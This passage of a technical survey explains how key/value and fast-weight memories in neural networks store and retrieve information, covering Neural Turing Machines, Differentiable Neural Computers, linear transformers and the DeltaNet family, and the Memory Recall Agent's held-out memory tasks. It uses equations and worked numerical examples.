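### Erasing and adding

To write, the controller emits an erase vector $e_t$, with numbers between 0 and 1, and an add vector $a_t$. Each row changes according to its write weight, with $\odot$ standing for multiplication element by element:

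$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i) \odot \left(1 - w_t(i)\, e_t\right) + w_t(i)\, a_t$$

Suppose a row holds (1, 0) and receives a write with weight 0.9, full erasure with $e_t = (1, 1)$, and an add vector of (0, 1). Erasing leaves (0.1, 0), and adding gives (0.1, 0.9). A tenth of the old content remains, and a second identical write would bring the row to (0.01, 0.99). The other 0.1 of the weight falls on other rows. If all of it falls on one that also holds (1, 0), that row becomes (0.9, 0.1), although the write was meant for the first row. Clean storage therefore depends on weightings that are concentrated on the intended row.

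### Copying, recalling and sorting

In the copy task, the machine receives a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and must then reproduce it without further input. Graves and colleagues trained it on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors and tested it on lengths up to 120. It made very few mistakes up to length 50. At 120 it got a few more bits wrong and duplicated one vector, so every later vector came out one step late. A plain LSTM deteriorated quickly beyond length 20, even though it had about 1.35 million parameters and the Neural Turing Machine had 17,000 or 68,000, depending on the controller.

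Aleš (2018), in a report also titled *Neural Turing Machines*, got better results from the same architecture. Of 10,000 test sequences of length 120, only 36 contained an error, and none had more than one wrong bit. Aleš also separated the test data from the training data by testing only on sequences in which exactly half the bits were ones and training only on the rest.

The machine's weightings show how it extrapolates to longer sequences. It writes each vector to the next slot, returns to the first slot when the input ends, and reads the slots in the same order. It uses matching by content only to find the first slot. Moving forward by one slot is the same operation at slot 100 as at slot 10, so length makes little difference until the 128 slots run out. Graves and colleagues say that location-based addressing was essential for some forms of generalisation, but they give no scores for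 a machine without it.

The success didn't fully extend to larger numbers of repetitions. In a variant of the task, the machine had to repeat a sequence up to ten times and then emit an end marker. When asked for more repetitions than in training, it kept copying fairly accurately but lost count, and it emitted the end marker after every repetition from the twelfth on. Aleš also found that doubling the length of the sequence caused errors in fewer than 1 percent of cases, while doubling the number of repetitions caused errors in 44 percent.

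Associative recall makes more use of content. The machine receives a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, followed by a repeat of one item, and must output the item that came after it in the list. It learned this in about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not mastered it after a million. Training used lists of two to six items, and one version of the machine was nearly perfect on lists of up to twelve. Graves and colleagues inspected the memory of another version to work out how it did the task. At the end of each item, the controller wrote a compressed summary of it to a single slot. When the query item arrived, the controller computed the same summary, found the matching slot and shifted forward by one, to where the next item began. The summary thus acted as a key and the following slots as its value, so the machine had learned to build something like a key/value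 memory inside one matrix, with keys linked to values by position.

In the sorting task, each vector came with a priority. The machine appears to have written each vector to a slot that depended on its priority, so that reading the slots in order produced the sorted list.

These tasks test content lookup less than they appear to. *Neural Turing Machines* shares several of them with its successor, and *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) notes that most of the successor's benchmark tasks can be solved without matching by content. The 2020 model predicts the slot directly and needs content lookup only for associative recall.

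### Trouble with training

Other researchers soon found the machine hard to train. Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015), in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, ran each model at least five times, and the original design rarely converged on associative recall. It also did poorly when the memory was large. Two of their variants, which added a second block of memory to smooth out changes in the first, converged more often.

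Part of the trouble came from details that the original paper had left open. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, examined seven public implementations. Users of some had reported gradients that turned into invalid numbers and ended the training. Five of the seven initially filled the memory with random numbers. Collier and Beel compared this with using a constant, 0.000001, and with learning the initial contents. With the constant, the machine learned to copy 3.5 times faster than with learned contents, while the randomly filled version did not learn the task in the time allowed. The machine also learned associative recall 5.3 times faster with the constant than with random numbers.

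With this change, their machine learned about as fast as the original paper had reported, and four to five times faster than an LSTM on the copy task. These figures are medians over ten runs, so a few runs could have failed without it showing. The test sequences were also no longer than those in training, so the results confirm the faster learning but not the extrapolation to longer sequences.

### The Differentiable Neural Computer

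*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) describes the Neural Turing Machine's successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer. It still has one matrix and matches queries to rows in the same way, but it replaces the shift with two other mechanisms. These address three weaknesses of the older machine: blocks of stored data could overlap, slots could not be marked for reuse, and the order of writes was lost whenever the machine jumped to a new part of the memory.

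The first mechanism allocates slots by usage. Each slot has a usage between 0 and 1, which rises when the controller writes to it. After a read, the controller can release the slot, which lowers its usage. When allocating a fresh slot, the mechanism gives most of the weight to the least used one. With usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, for example, the allocation weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0. A learned gate then sets how much of the write goes to fresh slots and how much updates slots that match a query, and a second gate can block the write altogether.

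The second mechanism keeps a table of temporal links. The entry $L_t(i,j)$ is close to 1 if slot $i$ was the next one written after slot $j$. If $p_{t-1}(j)$ measures how far slot $j$ was the last one written, then each write with weights $w_t$ updates the links by

$$L_t(i,j) = \left(1 - w_t(i) - w_t(j)\right) L_{t-1}(i,j) + w_t(i)\, p_{t-1}(j)$$

The first term weakens old links to and from the slots just written, and the second adds the new link. If the controller writes to slots 7, 2 and 9 in that order, later reads can follow the links from 7 to 2 and then to 9, even though the slots are not adjacent. The controller sets how much each read relies on following links forward, following them backward and looking up content.

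Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness*, point out flaws in both mechanisms. Releasing a slot changes its usage but leaves its content in place, so a later lookup can still find it. Small errors in the links multiply when a read follows a long chain. They erased released slots and added a sharpening step for the links, and their network then solved a long version of the repeated copying task on which the original network failed.

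### Compared with the dictionary

The Neural Turing Machine and the Differentiable Neural Dictionary differ in almost every choice that a memory's designer has to make.

| | Neural Turing Machine | Differentiable Neural Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to write | The controller, which learns this by training | A fixed rule, which stores every state |
| What happens to old content | New content blends into existing rows | New entries join the list, and only an exact match changes an old value |
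| How long the memory lasts | One input sequence | Many games |
| How large it grows | Fixed at 128 slots in the experiments | Up to 500,000 entries per action |
| How gradients treat writes | They pass back through each write to the controller | They adjust stored keys and values directly |

The last row of the table largely explains the others. The Neural Turing Machine's controller learns to write because gradient descent traces an error in the answer back through the read, into the memory row, and to the step when the controller wrote it. If the row doesn't change between the write and the read, the error passes back through it undiminished, but an intervening write with a weight of 0.9 and full erasure lets only a tenth of the error reach the older content. Training also has to keep a record of every intermediate step, which would be impractical over many games. The dictionary avoids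 this because its writing rule needs no training. Gradients adjust its stored keys directly, without passing back through the computation that originally produced them.

Having to learn how to write to memory makes the Neural Turing Machine slow to train. Pritzel and colleagues say that recurrent memories of this kind learn as slowly as other networks trained by gradient descent. They regard them as working memories, which keep track of recent observations within an episode and so solve a different problem from the dictionary. In the reported results, the dictionary helped an agent learn the same games from less play, while the Neural Turing Machine applied a learned procedure to longer inputs. The Differentiable Neural Computer is a little closer to the dictionary because it can put new content in an empty slot without blending, but its controller still has to learn when to do so, and its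 memory is also wiped between episodes.

### Binding a role to its filler in one row

A single column can still support binding. In the sentence "Mary spoke to John", Mary fills the role of subject. The controller could write a vector for "subject" in the first half of a row and a vector for "Mary" in the second. To find out who spoke, it would emit a query with "subject" in the first half and zeros in the second. If both vectors have length 1, the right row has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the query, while a row for an unrelated role scores about 0. The read returns the whole row, including Mary. The controller can also replace Mary with someone else and leave the role intact, because the erase vector can clear the second half alone.

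The Differentiable Neural Computer learned a scheme of this sort. Graves and colleagues trained it on random graphs and then, without further training, gave it part of the London Underground map as a list of connections. It stored each connection in one slot, as a starting station, a destination and a line. To follow a route, it emitted a query with the station and line filled in and the destination missing, and the read returned the complete connection. In one question, quoted in *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016), a traveller starts at Bond Street and goes one stop on the Central line, four on the Circle line and two on the Jubilee line, and the network has to name the final station. It answered 98.8 percent of such seven-step questions correctly, but found only 55.3 percent of shortest routes of four steps. An LSTM reached only 37 percent on the easiest lesson in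 the route-following training.

However, the design does not reserve part of a row for the role. The controller has to learn the layout, use it consistently and form queries that match it. Later researchers tested how well such networks do this, using role-filler tasks, abstract rules and, for the Differentiable Neural Computer, new words.

Cosine similarity makes the discovery harder because it compares the query with the whole row, including the part that the controller is trying to retrieve. Suppose the first number in each row is a tag, set to 1, and the query contains only the tag. If the rest of a row is three ones and some zeros, its similarity to the query is 0.5. If the rest is eight ones and some zeros, the similarity is 0.33. With a strength of 10, the first row gets about five times the weight of the second, although their tags are identical. In a memory with a separate key column,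 the two rows would get equal weight.

Csordás and Schmidhuber solved this with a mask rather than an added column. Their controller emits a number between 0.1 and 1 for each position in a row, and the machine multiplies both the query and the rows by these numbers before comparing them. This lets the controller choose at each lookup which part of the row acts as the key. In one test, the network stored pairs of vectors and had to recall the second of each pair from the first, and later the first from the second. It learned nearly opposite masks for the two directions. A memory with fixed columns would have to store each pair twice to allow recall in both directions.

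They also tested the network on bAbI, which has 20 kinds of questions about short, computer-generated stories. With their other two changes in place, the average error was 15.3 percent without masks and 11.0 percent with them. The standard deviations were 3.5 and 3.8 points, so the gap is not much larger than the spread. But this comparison isolates the separation of keys from values better than any of the Atari results, because the rest of the network stayed the same. The masked network has only one column, so the improvement came from leaving the values out of the match, which a second column would also do. The test questions were of the same kinds as those in training, so the result shows how well the network learned, not how far it could extrapolate.

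## Fast weights: associations held in a matrix

A fast-weight memory has no separate slots and adds every association to one matrix of weights, which changes while the network processes its input but never grows. In the Neural Turing Machine, entries mix only when a write spreads over several rows, whereas a fast-weight matrix mixes all of them. The matrix is therefore small and takes little compute to read, but individual entries can become hard to separate.

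### Adding up outer products

In *Correlation Matrix Memories*, Kohonen (1972) stored pairs of keys and values as a sum of products in a single matrix. The outer product of a value $v$ and a key $k$, written $v k^{\top}$, is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $v_i k_j$. After $N$ pairs, the matrix is

$$W = \sum_{n=1}^{N} v_n k_n^{\top}$$

To read from it, one multiplies it by a query $q$:

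$$W q = \sum_{n=1}^{N} v_n \,(k_n \cdot q)$$

A read multiplies each stored value by the dot product of its key with the query, then adds the results. If all keys have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), the dot product is 1 for the matching key and 0 for the others, so the read returns exactly the matching key's value.

Most keys are not orthogonal. Suppose the key (1, 0) has the value 1 and the key (0.6, 0.8) has the value 2. Both keys have length 1, but their dot product is 0.6. Because the values are single numbers, the matrix has one row, which is the sum of each key times its value: (1, 0) + (1.2, 1.6) = (2.2, 1.6). A query with the first key returns 2.2, which is its own value, 1, plus 0.6 times the other value. A query with the second key returns 2.6 instead of 2. If the second key had been (0, 1), both reads would have been correct.

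Anderson also proposed a similar model in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (1972). The connection between two neurons changes in proportion to the product of their activities, so storing an association adds an outer product to the matrix of connections. Paul Smolensky later used sums of outer products to bind roles to fillers, with roles as keys, and other researchers have since tested fast weights on similar binding tasks.

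### Networks that change other networks' weights

Kohonen's rule stores whatever pairs it receives, but in the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber built systems that learn what to store. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) describes a network with slow weights that learns to produce weight changes for a second network, whose fast weights serve as a short-term memory. Researchers now call such a system a fast weight programmer.

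One attraction of fast weights is their capacity. A recurrent network with 100 units carries 100 numbers from step to step, but it can have 10,000 connections between those units, and each could hold information about the recent past. Outputting 10,000 separate weight changes at every step would be unwieldy. As Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, the slow network only has to produce two short vectors, a key and a value, whose outer product gives all the changes.

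Ordinary layers build up their slow weights in much the same way. Gershman and colleagues restate a proof that a linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as its initial weights plus a key/value memory. The keys are all the inputs the layer received during training, and the values are the corresponding error signals. Fast weights, by contrast, change within a single input sequence, and a trained network produces their keys and values.

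### Hidden states stored against themselves

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, gave a simple recurrent network a fast-weight matrix $A$. At each step, the matrix fades a little and takes in the network's current state $h(t)$, the vector that it carries from one step to the next:

$$A(t) = \lambda A(t-1) + \eta\, h(t)\, h(t)^{\top}$$

The decay rate $\lambda$ was 0.9 in the experiment described below, and the learning rate $\eta$ was 0.5.

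To compute its next state, the network first combines the input $x(t)$ with the previous state through slow weights $U$ and $C$, which gives a preliminary state $h_0(t+1)$. It then refines this in an inner loop, while the contribution of the slow weights stays fixed:

$$h_{s+1}(t+1) = f\big(\left[U h(t) + C x(t)\right] + A(t)\, h_s(t+1)\big)$$

The function $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. (Ba and colleagues also rescale its input to keep the numbers in a stable range.) Writing out the matrix shows what the loop adds:

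$$A(t)\, h_s(t+1) = \eta \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-\tau}\, h(\tau)\, \big[h(\tau) \cdot h_s(t+1)\big]$$

The current state acts as a query, and the memory returns each earlier state weighted by its recency and its similarity to the query. The same vector $h(\tau)$ serves as both key and value, so this memory, like the Neural Turing Machine's, does not store keys separately from values.

The main test was nevertheless a key/value task. The network read a string such as "c9k8j3f1??c" and had to answer 9, the digit that followed the first c. The state after the 9 probably carried traces of both characters, so the second c could retrieve that state and the digit with it. By the time the second c appeared, the decay had reduced the stored state to 43 percent of its original strength.

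With 20 units, the fast-weight network got 1.81 percent of the test questions wrong, while an LSTM of the same size got 60.81 percent wrong. With 50 units the error rates were 0 and 1.85 percent, and with 100 units neither network made any errors. The fast weights therefore helped by adding memory capacity, since a matrix for 20 units has 400 entries, but an LSTM with enough units could do the task without them. The test strings were of the same kind as the training strings, so the experiment did not test generalisation to new conditions.

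Ba and colleagues tested a fast-weight network on classifying facial expressions in photographs of people who did not appear in training. The network processed small patches of each photograph in turn. It was right 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent for an LSTM and 88.2 percent for a convolutional network that processed all the patches at once. But the fast-weight network also received a signal for when to store information, so the memory alone may not explain its lead over the LSTM.

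### Attention without the softmax

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that a whole family of transformers uses fast weights. The argument takes one line of algebra. Without the softmax, attention weights each value by the plain dot product of its key with the query, and the terms can then be regrouped:

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i \left(k_i^{\top} q_t\right) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^{\top}\right) q_t = W_t\, q_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

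On the left, the model keeps every pair, compares the query with each key and then mixes the values. On the right, it adds each pair to a matrix as it arrives and multiplies the matrix by the query, which gives the same result. In the example, the first key scores 1 against itself and 0.6 against the second key, so a list of both pairs also returns $1 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 2 = 2.2$. This regrouping doesn't work with a softmax, which applies an exponential to each score separately and so needs the individual keys.

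This form of attention is called linear because the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. Softmax attention compares each new query with all earlier keys, so its computation grows with the square of the length. The matrix also has a fixed size, which is 4,096 numbers when keys and values have 64 numbers each. A list of pairs is larger than that after 32 tokens, and after 10,000 tokens it holds 1.28 million numbers.

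Many linear transformers also make the weights sum to one, as the softmax does. They pass keys and queries through a function $\phi$ that gives positive numbers, and divide by the total score:

$$y_t = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, \big(\phi(k_i) \cdot \phi(q_t)\big)}{\sum_i \phi(k_i) \cdot \phi(q_t)}$$

This needs only one more running sum, of the vectors $\phi(k_i)$. If $\phi$ leaves the example's keys unchanged, the two reads become 1.375 and 1.625. Each read is now a weighted average of the stored values, but it mixes them as much as before.

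Irie and Gershman conclude that, without a sharp function such as the softmax in the read, any memory that stores keys and values in separate slots can do no more than a single matrix, even if it grows without limit. The sharp function makes separate slots useful because it lets the read single one out.

### What gets lost in the sum

The Differentiable Neural Dictionary would keep the example's two pairs separate. The squared distance between the keys is 0.8, so a query with the first key gives kernel values of 1,000 and about 1.25, and the dictionary returns about 1.001. A sharp enough softmax would also keep the pairs separate, but the matrix has already added them together.

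The number of entries also can't be recovered from the matrix. The matrix (2.2, 1.6) could just as well have come from one pair, with a key of about (0.81, 0.59) and a value of 2.72, or from two pairs, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 2.2 and 1.6.

Deleting an entry is also difficult. Subtracting (1.2, 1.6) would remove the second pair exactly, but the system would need to have kept a copy of that pair. With only the key, the network can subtract the key multiplied by the value it currently returns, here 2.6 times (0.6, 0.8). That leaves (0.64, −0.48), so the second key now returns 0, but the first returns 0.64 instead of 1. Deleting a row from a dictionary would leave the other entry intact.

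Ba and colleagues' network makes room for new entries by fading all the old ones rather than removing particular ones. With a decay rate of 0.9, the first key in the example returns 2.1, of which only 0.9 now comes from its own value and 1.2 still comes from the newer pair.

These problems grow with the number of entries. At most 64 keys of 64 numbers can be orthogonal. Keys drawn at random overlap, with dot products typically around 0.125 in size, so 63 other values can together disturb a read about as much as the wanted value contributes. Training can spread the keys more evenly. Schlag and colleagues trained several memories to store random pairs and return the value for a given key. With 64-number keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. When $\phi$ expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 numbers, errors began at close to that many pairs. Softmax attention did best,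 although it had trouble learning the task perfectly with more than 500 pairs. Researchers have also built much larger, sparse fast-weight memories that use product keys to select a few rows for each write.

### Correcting the old value

Schlag and colleagues reduced the interference with the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960. Before writing a pair, the network reads what the matrix already returns for the new key, and it stores only the difference:

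$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t \left(v_t - W_{t-1} k_t\right) k_t^{\top}$$

The network computes the write strength $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, from its input. Each write is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the new value and the value the matrix returns for the same key.

In the example, the first pair gives the matrix (1, 0). The second key then returns 0.6, which is 1.4 short of its value of 2. With $\beta_t = 1$, the network adds 1.4 times (0.6, 0.8) and gets (1.84, 1.12). The second key then returns exactly 2. The first key returns 1.84, which is closer to its correct value of 1 than the 2.2 from simple addition, but still far off.

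The delta rule is most useful for changing a stored value. If the network stores 1 under a key of length 1 and later stores 5 under the same key, a read returns 6 with addition and 5 with the delta rule. Neural Episodic Control updates the value of an existing key by the same formula, but the change affects only one entry in its dictionary. In a matrix, the change alters the read for every key that is not orthogonal to the key being written, which is a small-scale form of catastrophic interference.

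The example's errors come from the writing rule, since the matrix (1, 1.75) would return 1 and 2 exactly. Going through both pairs again with the delta rule would lower the first read from 1.84 to 1.30, but a network reading a text usually sees each pair only once. *DeltaNet-PC* (Morrill and Zemel, 2026) uses recursive least squares, which finds almost exactly the best matrix in one pass. This method needs a second matrix of the same size to summarise the past keys, so that each write disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible. The system recalled sequences perfectly as long as they had no more items than the memory had dimensions. Accuracy declined gradually with longer sequences, such as 512 items for 256 dimensions, because a better writing rule cannot increase the matrix's capacity.

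The delta rule also helped with real text. Schlag and colleagues trained language models of about 90 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity was 33.0 with addition, 31.5 with the delta rule and 29.6 with softmax attention. In another test, the models carried their memory from one stretch of text to the next without ever clearing it. The additive model broke down, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta rule reached 29.4. Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps earlier keys and values in a list, did worse than the delta-rule model when its memory was the same size as the matrix (65.5) and better when its memory was 48 times larger (25.5).

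### DeltaNet and its successors

The model with the delta rule became known as DeltaNet. It was slow to train at first because each write depends on what the matrix holds after the previous one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, removed this obstacle. They rewrote the update as

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

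where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\beta_t = 1$ and the key has length 1, the factor in brackets erases whatever the matrix holds in the direction of the new key and leaves all orthogonal directions untouched. Products of such factors have a compact form, so a computer can process a text in chunks of 64 or 128 tokens without storing the matrix after every token.

Other designs make the matrix decay over time. RetNet uses a constant decay rate, and Mamba2 computes a new one for each token. Gated DeltaNet combines decay with the delta rule. The table compares what the rules return for the example's two keys, with no normalisation, a decay rate of 0.9 and full write strength.

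| How the memory stores a pair | Model | First key (correct: 1) | Second key (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds it | Basic linear attention | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Fades, then adds it | RetNet, Mamba2 | 2.1 | 2.54 |
| Corrects the old value | DeltaNet | 1.84 | 2.0 |
| Fades, then corrects the old value | Gated DeltaNet | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Solves for the best matrix | DeltaNet-PC | about 1 | about 2 |
| Gives it a separate slot | Differentiable Neural Dictionary | 1.001 | 1.999 |

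Decay brings the first read closer to 1 only because the old entry is disappearing. Irie and Gershman report that Gated DeltaNet does better than DeltaNet on language, but that decay was harmful in some games in their unpublished tests. They recommend trying both models on a new task.

### Recall compared with attention

Yang and colleagues trained DeltaNet and a standard transformer, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. The two predicted Wikipedia text almost equally well, with perplexities of 16.87 and 16.85. The transformer was better at extracting facts from web pages (66.6 percent to 49.5) and PDF files (27.4 to 17.2), while DeltaNet was better at answering questions about short passages (37.4 to 31.5). Replacing only two of DeltaNet's layers with full attention raised its scores on the three tasks to 71.0, 29.8 and 43.0, all higher than the transformer's. A few layers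 with exact recall may therefore be enough for this kind of retrieval.

Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, measured recall more directly. They trained small models from scratch on lists of random keys and values, then asked for the value of one key. Their main model was RWKV-7, which extends the delta rule. Its matrices held 16,384 numbers in total. It recalled only 7.5 percent of the values from lists of 1,024 pairs, while a transformer recalled all of them.

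When the researchers named the key before the list began, RWKV-7 recalled 95 percent. A model with a fixed memory has to select what to store as it reads, whereas attention can select after the question arrives. Naming the key first helped less when the memory was larger. With 128 pairs, it raised recall by 77 percentage points in a model whose memory held 8,192 numbers, by 28 points with 16,384 and hardly at all with 65,536. Each of these models was trained only once, so the exact figures could vary.

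Language models trained on ordinary text were much worse at using such a cue. Park and Yang gave them lists of fictional biographies and asked for details such as a person's birthplace. With 16 biographies, models of about 1.3 billion parameters, including DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, recalled only 5 to 10 percent of the details, and naming the person in advance made almost no difference. Pythia, a transformer of similar size, did no better, so the fixed memory cannot be the only cause. After training on the task, Pythia recalled nearly everything from up to 32 biographies but failed with 64 or more, when the list was longer than the texts it was originally trained on. After the same training, Gated DeltaNet recalled only 12 to 17 percent without a cue but 84 to 93 percent with one, even from 256 biographies.

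RWKV-7 improved both with and without a cue. Its recall at 64 biographies rose from 13 to 84 percent without a cue, so much of its earlier failure came from too little training on the task rather than too little memory capacity. The models still handled the cue crudely. Telling Gated DeltaNet to ignore a person raised its recall of that person by 58 points, apparently because the name alone was enough to trigger storage.

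### When a small memory generalises better

Exact recall is not always an advantage. In another experiment, Park and Yang showed models some of the pixels of a handwritten digit, each as a position and a value, and trained them only to return pixels they had seen. A transformer did this perfectly, and RWKV-7 was 97 percent accurate. When the models were then tested on pixels they had not seen, the transformer scored 50 percent, no better than chance, because it treated every missing pixel as background. RWKV-7 scored 86 percent and could draw in missing strokes.

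It also scored 80 percent on missing pixels of handwritten letters, although it had trained only on digits. Filling in each pixel with its most common value in the digits gave 74 percent, so what the model learned transferred modestly to new shapes. Park and Yang attribute these results to compression. A model has to learn what digits look like when it can't store every pixel, but not when it can simply copy them.

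The benefit doesn't seem to depend on holding the associations in a matrix, since limiting the number of slots can have a similar effect. In a related task with letter shapes, a transformer that could keep only 288 tokens filled in the gaps with an error of 0.73, against 1.63 for one with full attention.

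## The Memory Recall Agent: key/value memory tested on held-out tasks

The Memory Recall Agent stores every step of an episode in a key/value memory and, like Neural Episodic Control (NEC), is trained by reward. Fortunato, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, together with 13 tasks that require memory. NEC was tested on the games it trained on, but Fortunato, Tan and colleagues kept some sizes, delays and objects out of training. On the held-out versions, adding the memory to an LSTM raised the average score by about ten percentage points. Every agent still did much worse there than in training, and on one task the LSTM did better without the memory.

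### What a slot holds

At each step $t$, a convolutional network turns the screen into an embedding $x_t$ of 256 numbers. An LSTM then updates its state $h_t$, which has 512 or 1,024 numbers depending on the task, and the agent chooses its action from this state. The agent also writes both vectors to a slot $i$, along with a key of 128 numbers:

$$p_i = x_t, \qquad v_i = h_t, \qquad k_i = W_k[p_i, v_i] + b_k$$

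The square brackets join the two vectors end to end, and $W_k$ and $b_k$ are learned weights. The value is the LSTM state $v_i$. The agent keeps the embedding $p_i$ only to recompute the key later.

To read, the agent computes a query from the current embedding and the previous LSTM state. It finds the ten nearest keys and averages their values with NEC's inverse-distance kernel:

$$q_t = W_q[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_q, \qquad m_t = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \propto \frac{1}{\epsilon + \lVert q_t - k_j \rVert^2}$$

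The LSTM receives the read result $m_t$, a mixture of its own earlier states, together with the new embedding. If the agent once reached a goal near a red building, for example, seeing the building again could bring back the LSTM's state from that time. The LSTM has to learn how to use what it retrieves, whereas NEC's dictionary returns an estimate of future reward that the agent can act on directly.

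The memory holds 1,024 or 2,048 steps. When it is full, each new entry replaces the oldest one, even if the agent retrieves that entry often, whereas NEC would keep it. The agent wipes the memory after every episode. Fortunato and colleagues call the LSTM a working memory and the buffer an episodic memory, but "Neural Episodic Control" would probably have called both working memories, since neither outlasts the episode.

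### Jumpy backpropagation

Suppose the agent passes a landmark at step 100, retrieves the memory of it at step 900 and then goes the wrong way. To learn from the mistake in the usual way, gradient descent would have to trace the error back through the 800 steps in between. *Sparse Attentive Backtracking* (Ke, Goyal and colleagues, 2018) describes the common shortcut of cutting the sequence into pieces and tracing errors only within each piece. The Memory Recall Agent's pieces are 20 to 200 steps long, so an error traced this way would never reach step 100.

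The memory offers a more direct route, because the read at step 900 uses the entry from step 100. But following it all the way would soon become too expensive. The state stored at step 100 depended on a read of its own, which returned a mixture of ten earlier states, each of which depended on ten others. Fortunato and colleagues therefore place a stop-gradient at the write, which makes training treat the stored embedding and LSTM state as constants:

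$$k_i = W_k[\text{SG}(p_i), \text{SG}(v_i)] + b_k$$

The function SG leaves its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. The weights $W_k$ and $b_k$ are outside it, so training can still change them. At each read, the agent recomputes the keys of the ten nearest entries from the stored vectors and the current weights, and the error adjusts those weights. The researchers call this jumpy backpropagation because the error jumps straight from the read to the computation of the key.

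The search for the ten nearest entries uses the keys as the agent first wrote them, since recomputing every key at every step would be slow. These keys can go out of date. In a simplified case with single numbers, a stored embedding of 2 and a weight of 0.5 give a key of 1. If training then raises the weight to 0.6, the search still uses 1, while the kernel uses the recomputed key, 1.2. Fortunato and colleagues saw no harm from searching with outdated keys.

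Without jumpy backpropagation, the agent did worse than the full version on five of the 13 tasks and equally well on the other eight. If the keys were untrained in the version without it, which is the natural reading, then learned keys helped on those five tasks.

In the Memory Recall Agent, the gradient from a read can improve how the agent finds an old entry, but not what it stored there. The LSTM of Ke and colleagues also retrieves a few of its past states, but the gradient flows into those states and a few steps before them, so it can change how the network formed them.

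### Learning what to store

Something else must therefore make the stored states useful. Reward partly does this, through errors within each piece of the sequence. Fortunato and colleagues also added an auxiliary loss, a second training target that doesn't depend on reward. They took it from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018).

Contrastive predictive coding trains a network to recognise its own future. From the LSTM state $h_t$, the network has to pick out the embedding of the screen $\tau$ steps later from a set of candidates, the rest of which come from other moments. It gives the correct one the probability

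$$P = \frac{\exp\left(x_{t+\tau}^{\top} B_\tau h_t\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(x_j^{\top} B_\tau h_t\right)}$$

where $B_\tau$ is a learned matrix and the sum runs over all candidates. The loss is $-\log P$. With 20 candidates and no idea which is right, $P$ is 5 percent and the loss about 3.0. At 90 percent, the loss falls to about 0.1. (The Memory Recall Agent uses a variant with an extra penalty for wrong candidates, and looks 10 or 50 steps ahead.)

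To do this well, the LSTM state has to contain information about where the agent is and what it will see next, including things currently out of view. Van den Oord and colleagues had already added the loss to an agent with an LSTM and no external memory, and the agent learned better on four of five tasks in simulated 3D worlds. The fifth was a game of laser tag, which they suspect needs no memory.

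As an alternative, Fortunato and colleagues tried a reconstruction loss, which trains the LSTM state to reproduce the current image and the latest action and reward.

### Thirteen tasks and their held-out versions

The tasks fall into four families. Four of the tasks imitate psychology laboratory experiments. In Arbitrary Visuomotor Mapping, the agent sees a series of images, each paired with a direction to look in, and must look in that direction again when the image returns. In Continuous Recognition, the agent must decide whether an image has appeared before, and in Change Detection, whether two patterns separated by a delay are the same. In What Then Where, the agent sees one handwritten digit and later has to find it among four.

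In the Spot the Difference tasks, the agent walks from one room through a corridor to a nearly identical room and must find the object that has changed. In the four navigation tasks, it searches an arena for a goal, then reappears at a random spot and must find its way back to the goal. In Transitive Inference, the last task, the agent must work out the order of a set of objects from comparisons between neighbours.

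The website for the suite, *Memory Tasks Suite*, explains Transitive Inference with five objects, A to E, in order of increasing value. The agent first sees the pairs A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and E, in random order, and has to choose the more valuable object in each pair before the next one appears. Then it has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together. B and D were each the more valuable object in one earlier pair and the less valuable in another, so the agent has to infer the answer from their pairings with C.

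Training used chains of five and seven objects in ten colours, such as red, green and pink. One holdout test used six objects and the other eight, both in ten new colours, such as teal and olive. The final choice is always between the second object and the second to last, so the agent has to connect two or four comparisons in training, three in the first test and five in the second.

In the other tasks, agents also train at a small and a large scale, and the researchers test them at a scale in between (interpolation) and at one larger than both (extrapolation).

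| Task | Scale | Training | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Also new in both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visuomotor Mapping, Continuous Recognition | Trials per episode | 50 | 40 | 75 | Images |
| Change Detection | Delay | 2–8 and 64–128 | 16–32 | 130–250 | Colours |
| What Then Where | Delay | 4–8 and 32–128 | 16 and 64 | 132–256 | Digits |
| Spot the Difference: Basic, Passive, Motion | Seconds in the corridor | 0 and 10 | 5 | 15 | Colours or motions |
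| Spot the Difference: Multi-Object | Objects | 2–3 and 5–6 | 4 | 7 | Colours |
| Navigation (three arenas) | Width | 10 and 20 | 15 | 25 | Goal areas |
| Navigation (maze) | Width | 11 and 21 | 15 | 27 | Goal areas |
| Transitive Inference | Objects | 5 and 7 | 6 | 8 | Colours |

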